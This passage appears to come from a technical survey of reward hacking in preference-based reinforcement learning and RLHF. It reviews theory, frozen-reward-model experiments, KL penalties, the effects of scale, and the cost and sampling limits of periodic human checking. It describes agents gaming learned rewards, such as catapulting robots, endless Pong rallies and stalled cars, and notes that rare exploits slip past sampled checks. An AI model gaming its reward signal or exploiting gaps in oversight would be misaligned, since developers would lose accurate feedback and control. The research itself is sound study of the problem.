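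They also explain the fall geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and together these points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving along it from inside the solid raises both rewards at first. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

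Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a stronger claim, calling reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model of workers whose employer can measure only part of the job. In their version, the agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent then puts too little effort into the qualities that aren't evaluated.

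The proof is valid within this model, but it doesn't show that training makes things worse. It compares the agent with an ideal one, so an agent that training has greatly improved can still count as distorted. It also assumes that the qualities compete for effort, but they don't have to. Hopper learned to flip even with OpenAI's handwritten formula, which ignored landings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the more careful claim that an incomplete score doesn't by itself prove that hacking must occur.

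### Limits on the damage

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* examines how a reward model with low training error can still produce a bad policy. In the Hopper example, the reward model's average error on early behaviour is 0.0005 points, yet the policy that maximises its score earns no true reward.

A theorem in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a tiny error becomes a large loss. Its proof implies that the reward model's overestimate can grow by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$ as the policy changes. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors on the original behaviour, and $\chi^2$ (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the policy has moved. It equals the average ratio of new to old probability, taken over the new behaviour, minus 1. For early Hopper, $\sigma$ is 0.05. A policy that always catapults does so 10,000 times as often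 as before, so $\chi^2$ is 9,999 and its square root is about 100. The limit is therefore about 5 points, equal to the error on the catapult.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on the same idea. They consider Skalse and colleagues' condition too restrictive to be useful, since almost no realistic proxy can meet it. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

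On this definition, even a very high correlation is not enough. In the Hopper example, the correlation between score and true reward before training is 0.995, but pure catapulting lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 0. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

$$G \ge \frac{\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Here $G$ is the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and $\tilde G$ is its gain in proxy reward. Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, and $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the same policy. The theorem requires that the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy does. For the Hopper agent with $\beta = 1$, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.21 points, and the actual gain is 0.23. For pure catapulting, it allows a loss of 1.5 points, which is also the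 actual loss.

The formula suggests training on the proxy with a penalty on $\chi^2$. Language models are usually trained with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. For a move to pure catapulting, the KL divergence is 9.2 and $\chi^2$ is 9,999.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalties in five environments. One was a simulator of diabetes patients in which the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy's true reward was about −73,000. Unrestricted training on the proxy lowered it to −599,000, while training with a $\chi^2$ penalty on the situations the policy reached raised it to −48,000. However, they report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer without access to the true reward couldn't choose that strength as reliably. A follow-up,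 *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains the agent against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

How well a penalty works also depends on how often extreme errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that heavy tails, meaning a relatively high chance of enormous errors, can make optimisation harmful instead of merely useless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high score, almost no KL penalty and no more true reward than at the start. For example, an agent could behave normally 999 times out of 1,000 and once produce something with a score of a million. Its average score would rise by about 1,000, although its behaviour had barely changed.

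Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for cases where large errors are very rare and the errors are independent of the true reward. In those cases, the true reward can grow without limit as the penalty weakens. They tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, but they admit that independence seems to fail in practice. It fails in the catapult example, where the only error falls on the worst behaviour. Optimisation still ruins the agent's behaviour there, even though no score exceeds 5.

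Another option is to stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably prevents the true reward from falling, if the developer knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule always worked in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the assumed limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

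All these guarantees depend on a number that describes how the learned reward relates to the true one, such as an angle, a correlation or the spread of the errors. A developer can estimate it from human judgements of early behaviour, but a few catapults that nobody has seen yet can change it a lot. The theorems also assume a fixed learned reward, but in the original method people keep comparing new clips, and a single comparison could start to correct the catapult's score. None of the theorems predicts whether a real agent will discover the catapult, which depends on the body, the training algorithm and the length of the run.

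## Controlled experiments with a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model gets no new human comparisons while an agent trains against it. Researchers freeze the model to see what an agent does with a reward that nobody corrects. They also need a separate measure of the true reward, such as the score of an Atari game, which they hide from the agent.

An agent can finish training with a low score for reasons other than reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a low score: the reward model may fit the answers badly, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the labellers may make mistakes, or the labellers may want something other than a high score. A simulated labeller rules out the last two, because it bases its answers on the score itself. Researchers can measure the reward model's fit directly and check the predicted reward to see whether the agent is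 maximising it. If the predicted reward rises while the score falls, the agent has found behaviour that the model overrates.

Freezing the reward model also makes predicted reward comparable over time. While the model is still learning, the same behaviour can earn 2 points early in training and 1 point later. Once the model is frozen, a lasting rise in predicted reward has to come from a change in behaviour. But freezing also prevents new human feedback from correcting the model, so these experiments show what can go wrong without correction. They don't measure how often hacking occurs when people keep giving feedback.

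### Comparisons from the start of training only

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one test, called "no online queries", they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A simulated labeller gave 700 answers for each robotics task and about 5,000 for each Atari game. The results are averages over five runs for robotics and three for Atari.

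The full method used the same number of answers for robotics and 5,500 for Atari, so the two versions differed mainly in when the answers arrived. The version with early answers performed poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. This led to extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence of shots.

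Christiano and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, saying that the reward model, trained only on early clips, had captured just part of the true reward. They don't say which part was missing in Pong, but it was probably the value of scoring. An untrained player misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so most informative comparisons would show that missing the ball is bad, and very few would show that getting it past the opponent is good. If the model had learned only to penalize misses, an endless rally would earn the highest reward.

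They concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". The test supports this well for the tasks they tried, since the number of answers can't explain the difference. But the evidence doesn't establish it as a general rule, because the labeller was a program and the paper reports only that the rallies happened "sometimes", without a count.

The rallies were also a mild failure, because an agent that never wins or loses a point does better than an untrained one, which loses almost every point. Laidlaw and colleagues call a policy reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the base policy, so the Pong agent wouldn't count under their definition. It counts under the broader definition because it raised the reward used in training and still failed to play to win.

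The frozen reward model in this test had been trained only on beginners' play. The test doesn't show whether it would be safe to freeze a model trained on an agent's play as the agent became good at the game.

### Freezing a reward model that has already worked

Ibarz and colleagues tested frozen reward models on nine Atari games in 2018. In their normal procedure, an agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps while the reward model kept learning from new comparisons, up to 6,800 in total. For the frozen test, they took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

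The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing model, even though having a finished reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. With continued updates, agents had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. With the frozen model, the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the actual score collapsed.

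The cause seems to be bad timing in the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that it generally matched the game score better over stretches of 1,000 steps than over stretches of 25. Because each preference compares whole clips, here 25 steps or 1.7 seconds long, the model may credit the approach to a key with some of the reward for picking it up. This hardly matters over a normal game, because an agent that approaches a key usually picks it up. But an agent can learn to approach the key repeatedly without picking it up, and collect the misplaced reward each time.

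Ibarz and colleagues added all three games to the usual set because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are also rare, so most pairs of clips end in a tie and the reward model gets fewer informative answers. Rare points probably make loopholes more attractive too, since the agent can soon earn more by repeating a small reward than by playing properly.

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that they "only found persistent reward hacking when the preference feedback was frozen", and that keeping a human in the training loop is therefore effective against hacking in Atari games. The finding of persistent hacking with frozen feedback is well supported. They gave the frozen condition an advantage by choosing the best reward model for each game, and three agents still ruined their scores.

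The other half is weaker because in most of the experiments the "human in the loop" was a program that read the game score, and all nine tasks were Atari games. It also covers only "persistent" exploitation, since the agents did exploit the reward model temporarily while feedback continued. In Pong and Breakout, the human judges preferred hits to points, so dropping the ball sometimes brought more reward even while they kept giving feedback. Someone who wanted a high score would still consider that reward hacking.

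The small number of runs is a further weakness. Each setting had three, and the published curves of rising reward and falling score show one run per game. If lasting hacking occurred in one run out of ten, three runs would miss it 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). That rate is plausible. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a test of agents trained on a reward model that was frozen after an initial phase, with ten runs per environment. In one environment, one of the ten runs collapsed severely, with a predicted return far above anything the agent could have earned, yet the average across all ten barely moved. Freezing the model did no harm in environments where it had already learned the true reward from the early data.

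Ibarz and colleagues also changed two things at once by freezing the reward model and starting a new agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked more closely at what happens when a new agent learns from an old reward model. They used Half-Cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, with simulated answers. For each setting, they trained ten reward models alongside an agent, froze them, and trained five new agents on each.

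They varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, but kept the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the original agent better, as expected, but made the new agents worse. They suggest that a well-practised agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns to tell good running from very good running but gets few examples of the stages between flailing and running, which a new agent has to pass through. They didn't test this hypothesis separately.

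The reward model lacked clips of skilled play in Pong and probably lacked clips of clumsy play in Half-Cheetah. In both cases, the agent had to go through a kind of play that the comparisons hadn't covered. A reward model can therefore guide one agent successfully and still describe the task poorly, and checking only the agent that trained alongside it won't reveal the problem.

McKinney and colleagues also found that averaging several reward models can help. They built a small world with two rooms, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent rarely left that room, so the comparisons included little information about the outer room, and single reward models sometimes assigned a very high reward to places in it by accident. New agents trained on a single model often did much worse than the original agent. Those trained on the average of five models all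 did at least as well as the original, because the accidental errors partly cancelled out. The original agent performed about the same with a single model as with the average.

Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model, so averaging several might have prevented some of their failures. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. Christiano and colleagues normally averaged three models, and their Pong agent still learned to rally forever, presumably because the same clips were missing from all three models' training data.

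### A large reward model in place of people

A game score makes the true reward easy to measure, but chat models have no such score. To track how the quality of their answers changes during training, researchers would have to pay people to judge a huge number of answers at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

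This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in its network). Gao and colleagues used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, and held back 10% of these comparisons for testing. They used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against a frozen proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

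They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n*. Best-of-*n* leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes *n* answers to each prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

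$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. If the policy hasn't changed, the divergence is 0. If it now always gives an answer that used to have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats.

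For best-of-*n*, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which behaves more like an ordinary distance.

As optimisation increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

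Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how much the policy gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak lies at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$. Setting this to zero gives

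$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

The formulas also show when the gain has disappeared. This happens at twice the peak distance (four times the KL divergence at the peak) under best-of-*n*, and at $e$ times the peak distance (about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak) under reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing the values, so the following case uses invented ones. Let $\alpha$ be 1, and let $\beta$ be 0.4 for a small proxy and 0.35 for a larger one. The gains under reinforcement learning, in standard deviations of the gold score, are:

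| KL divergence (nats) | Gain, small proxy | Gain, larger proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.94 |
| 148 | 0.01 | 1.53 |

With the small proxy, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20 nats and falls back to where it started by 148 nats. With the larger proxy, $\beta$ is only an eighth lower, but the gold score peaks a quarter higher, at twice the KL divergence. At 4 nats the two gold scores are almost the same, so someone who tested both proxies early in training might conclude that the small one was good enough.

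The rise and fall is more certain than the exact formulas. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, which is a serious test. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well, so those data don't distinguish between the two shapes.

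Random, normally distributed errors unrelated to quality can't explain the fall, because they would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and the policy would then write answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen overlong answers in other experiments with the same set-up. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology.

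One of their examples also shows the limits of the gold model. The prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, the small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, above the sponge. Most people would surely prefer the sponge. A single question proves little, and Gao and colleagues note that the clean curves appear only in averages, but the gold model is clearly an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

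Using a gold model in place of human labellers affects how far the curves apply outside the laboratory. The gold model always gives the same answer the same score, and it has the same basic design as the proxies, so they may miss some of the same flaws. More importantly, the experiment defines the gold score as the truth. It can measure how far a proxy departs from its labeller, but not whether the labeller is wrong about what is good, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

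### What larger reward models and more comparisons change

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, over-optimisation was milder with larger proxies. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the early gains were similar but larger proxies allowed more training before the decline.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes an Nvidia training pipeline, supports the same conclusion without using a gold model. Nvidia trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same language model. With the smallest reward model, the reward rose largely because the answers got longer. With the largest, answer lengths stayed much more stable, and the language model did better on a benchmark that separates substance from style. This is useful evidence from a realistic training process, but benchmarks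 only indirectly measure what users want.

More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues expected larger proxies to pass this threshold with far fewer comparisons, as other internal results at OpenAI had apparently suggested. They didn't, so the threshold may be specific to this set-up. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

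They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They model answers as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt at hand. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Suppose $p$ is 0.01 and there are 10,000 comparisons. The data term is then 5.3, so moving the policy further than 5.3 nats can't raise the limit, which is 3.26 standard deviations. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.45.

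The data term reflects a limit on selection. If comparisons are the only source of information about quality, a policy can do no better than pick the best answer that appeared in them. The best of a million random answers is only slightly better than the best of ten thousand.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. The peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. The trend held even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

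The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. For the smallest proxy, though, $\log M$ fits almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written, and a program made the comparisons. Their result concerns comparisons gathered in advance, so it doesn't show that people would face the same diminishing returns if they could choose new comparisons after seeing what the agent does.

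The kinds of errors a proxy makes matter, as well as the amount of data it is trained on. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. If a proxy ranks those badly, the results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. A proxy that distinguishes excellent answers from good ones can guide training well even if it confuses mediocre answers with bad ones.

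### The KL penalty

The KL penalty that developers often add to training replaces the score $\hat r$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.1$, an answer that has become 1,000 times more likely loses 0.69 points. On average, the policy loses $\lambda$ times its KL divergence. Training then slows down and settles where a further gain in score no longer covers the cost.

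Gao and colleagues trained policies with different values of the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. The penalty made training settle earlier, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

In the invented case above, a penalty that held the policy at 20 nats would preserve the full gain of 1.79. The same penalty would lose some of the gain with the larger proxy, whose peak is at 41 nats. Developers need to know the gold curve to choose the right strength, and they don't know it when the labels come from people. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings. Their algorithm already limits how much the policy can change in each update, which slows its drift even when $\lambda$ is zero.

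*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares training under a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, with training that instead rewards variety in the answers. When well tuned, the KL-penalised runs stayed stable and close to the original model. The variety reward did not reliably prevent over-optimisation. Under it, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at KL values that models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached without an immediate collapse. A KL limit that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

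These findings are compatible because a penalty can prevent a collapse by keeping the policy near its starting point, even if it doesn't improve the direction in which the policy moves.

### Do more capable agents hack more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward hacking with nine flawed reward functions in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. People wrote these functions by hand, so the experiments don't involve a reward model. But the functions stayed fixed during training, like a frozen reward model, and Pan and colleagues could compute the true reward separately.

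They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger agents earned lower true reward than smaller ones with five of the nine rewards. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

In one of the traffic tasks, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could keep moving fast, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys. Testing only the smaller networks would have given a developer little warning of this behaviour.

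The pattern wasn't universal. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger agents flew more skilfully, so they both survived longer and scored more. Whether the glucose case counts as a failure depends on what one takes the true goal to be. The larger agents lowered patients' health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as the cost to the patient, though many patients would disagree.

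With learned rewards, the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A comparison of two sizes, one five times the other, can't rule out a sudden change like the one Pan and colleagues saw over a much wider range.

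*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its reward models are language models that write out a verdict. When the reward models gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. When the reward models reasoned first, the largest policy reached the highest gold rating but also began to decline first, at around training step 130, compared with step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and near the end of the recorded period for the two smallest.

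The newer result doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from their starting points, while the newer experiment compares them after equal numbers of training steps. If a larger policy moved further per step than a smaller one, it would peak at an earlier step even if both peaked at the same KL divergence. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy moved less per step, so this explanation is uncertain.

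*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used frozen language models as judges and counted how often they accepted wrong answers. Its results on policy size were also mixed: larger policies made a difference only with some judges and under some conditions. Like Gao and colleagues, it compared just two policy sizes, so it can't rule out a threshold at which hacking suddenly becomes worse.

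## Periodic human checking: how it works and what it costs

A frozen reward model fails because nobody judges what the agent starts doing after the comparisons stop. Periodic human checking addresses this by having people compare samples of the agent's current behaviour at intervals throughout training. A program then retrains the reward model on their answers. Christiano and colleagues included these checks in their method from the start and removed them only as a test.

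### What one answer does to the catapult

In the invented Hopper example, the reward model gives the catapult 5 points and a proper backflip 2, which corresponds to a 95% probability that a person would choose the catapult. Suppose a program shows both clips to someone who sees the robot land on its head and chooses the backflip. The model gave that choice a probability of 4.74%, so the loss is $-\ln 0.0474 = 3.05$. If the person had chosen the catapult, the loss would have been 0.05.

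Retraining changes the network's weights to reduce this loss, either by lowering the catapult's score or by raising the backflip's. Once the catapult scores less than the backflip, the algorithm that was making catapults common starts making them rare, and the agent has to get its reward from other behavior.

The 10% allowance for careless answers weakens the correction. It raises the predicted probability of the person's answer to $0.9 \times 0.0474 + 0.05 = 0.093$, so the loss is only 2.4. The push on the gap between the two scores falls by more than half, from 0.95 to 0.44, because a surprising answer may be a mistake. The push almost disappears for very large errors, and would be less than 0.001 if the gap were 10 points. Such an error is easier to correct in stages, for example by comparing the catapult with a slightly less extreme jump.

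A single answer may not reach every reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their three models on a random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, and each sample leaves out about 37% of them. On average, two of the three models train on each answer, and about one answer in twenty reaches none of them.

The person also doesn't give a reason for their answer. They objected to the landing, but the catapult also differed from the backflip in height and number of turns, so the reward model might learn to penalise jumps above 3 metres. The agent could then jump 2.9 metres, turn over twice and land on its head, which still scores 3.9 under the old rule. A person would have to reject that jump in another check, and perhaps several more jumps after it, before the landing was the only thing that all the rejected clips had in common.

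Ibarz and colleagues compare this process to adversarial training, a way to make image classifiers more robust. Researchers search for small changes to a picture that make the classifier mislabel it, then add the changed pictures to the training data with the correct labels. In preference learning, the agent itself finds the reward model's errors, because training pushes it towards behaviour that the model scores too highly.

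Unlike adversarial training, periodic human checking needs a person to judge each new exploit. A slightly altered picture of a panda is still a panda, so no one has to label it again. Adversarial training also searches for errors deliberately, while an agent finds only the errors it meets on its way to a higher reward. The rest stay in the reward model, where a different agent may find them later. And people can reject a catapult only after it has happened. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot would have landed on its head before anyone could reject the movement.

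### Schedules and costs

For the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began, using clips of an untrained agent. With 700 comparisons, that makes 175. They then asked for new ones at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000},$$

where $T$ is the number of frames so far. The rate drops to a half after 2 million frames, a quarter after 6 million and a tenth after 18 million. This was a compromise between having a good reward model early and still being able to adapt it later. Real people kept to the schedule only roughly. One contractor's departure from it made Hopper's progress irregular on the ordinary task of moving right.

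Ibarz and colleagues collected 6,800 comparisons for each Atari game, 500 before the main training and the rest during its 50 million steps, at a decreasing rate. They estimate that a person can make 750 comparisons an hour, so one game takes one person about nine hours. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience.

The simulated labeller answered after every 100,000 steps, but people answered only about every six hours. In that time the agent took about 1.2 million steps, equivalent to 22 hours of play at normal speed. The reward model was effectively frozen between answers because it received no new data. Periodic checking therefore still trains the agent on a frozen reward model, but for shorter periods, so the agent has less time to exploit each version of the model.

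The checking was cheap. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues put the labour at about \$36, for five hours at the US minimum wage, and the computing at about \$25 for a day's training. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little, since the two costs were already similar. Checking all fifty million steps of training, which make a million pairs of clips, would have taken 1,000 hours at the same speed and cost about \$7,250.

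These figures are for clips that people can judge in a few seconds, at 2017 prices. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening even in a short clip, and beyond a certain length the judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which this was true. This makes good use of people's time, but clips that short may end before the robot lands.

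Ibarz and colleagues first had the agent imitate recordings of an expert, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Recordings provide far more information than answers to comparisons, which yield only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

### What a small sample misses

If a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of all clips, and people see $n$ clips at random, the chance that they see it at least once is

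$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

People who check 100 clips have a 63% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of clips, but only a 10% chance of seeing one that occurs in 0.1%. For a 95% chance, they would need to check about 300 clips for the 1% behaviour and 3,000 for the 0.1% behaviour.

The falling schedule makes late exploits harder to catch. The following estimates apply the formula to the schedule of Ibarz and colleagues, with one round of human answers every 1.2 million steps:

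| Steps so far | Clips per round | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour | Chance of seeing a 0.1% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 630 | 99.8% | 47% |
| 20 million | 252 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 million | 115 | 69% | 11% |

A successful exploit doesn't stay rare, and a periodic check can catch it in time because the agent has to use it often before it affects the average true reward much. In the Hopper example, catapults make up 0.3% of the behaviour under a strong penalty for change, and 100 random clips would include one only about a quarter of the time. With a penalty half as strong, they make up 6.6%, and 100 clips would almost certainly include one. At that point the average true reward is still higher than it was before training.

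This argument fails when a single occurrence does great damage. If a robot arm hits a bystander in one clip out of 10,000, a hundred random clips have about a 1% chance of showing it. The argument also fails if the agent's behaviour changes very quickly between checks.

Checks can also come too late. When 81% of Hopper's behaviour is catapults, only 31% of random pairs contain exactly one catapult, and at 99.8%, only 0.4% do. People who see two catapults can't say they would rather have a backflip, so their answers barely help. A program can avoid this by pairing new clips with old ones. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) describes pairing a clip made since the last retraining with one made before it, although its listed experimental settings include only random pairs and pairs chosen by disagreement.

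### Choosing which clips people see

Random sampling wastes human answers on pairs that the reward model already predicts well. Christiano and colleagues instead drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and chose those on which several reward models disagreed most. This method helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice on Atari games and slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it.

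Disagreement between reward models is a poor way to find an error they all share. Suppose three models score the catapult at 4, 5 and 6 points, and all score the backflip at 2. They predict an 88%, 95% and 98% chance that a person will choose the catapult. The models disagree much more about a pair of ordinary flips with predictions of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the program would pick the flips for a person to compare. It would pick the catapult only if at least one model had learned, perhaps by luck, to give bad landings low scores.

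Another option is to look where the predicted reward is high. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, gave each stretch of behaviour an optimistic score,

$$u=\mu+\lambda s,$$

where $\mu$ is its predicted quality, $s$ is the uncertainty of that prediction and $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Pairs with a high combined score were more likely to go to a person. One of their reasons was that this finds and corrects overestimates. It suits the catapult well, because its 5 points put it near the top of the list even when it is very rare and all the models agree. The reward model scores all the behaviour anyway, so the search adds little cost. It is less useful for finding good behaviour that the model underrates.

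Merk and colleagues trained a quadrotor in simulation to fly continuous vertical loops, using five reward models and clips of 1.25 seconds. They used disagreement among the models to choose half of the pairs of clips for comparison, and they also gave the agent a bonus for flying in ways that the models scored differently. The bonus leads the agent to where the reward models are likely to be wrong, but if people are still checking, it is better for the agent to find an error early, while they can correct it.

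One person gave 1,000 usable answers out of 1,064 comparisons, and the whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The agent learned the loop and flew it on a real 220-gram drone, so the method can work on a fast acrobatic task outside a simulator.

Merk and colleagues tested their additions with simulated answers, using three runs per version. On the drone, the standard method averaged 239 points, and a new way of fitting the reward models raised this to 281. Adding the bonus lowered it to 154, and also resetting the worst reward model before each retraining raised it to 382. Merk and colleagues credit the bonus with one of the largest gains, which is true of a simulated walking task but not of the drone. The spread between runs was up to 187 points, so the order of the versions is uncertain. No version isolated the effect of choosing pairs by disagreement.

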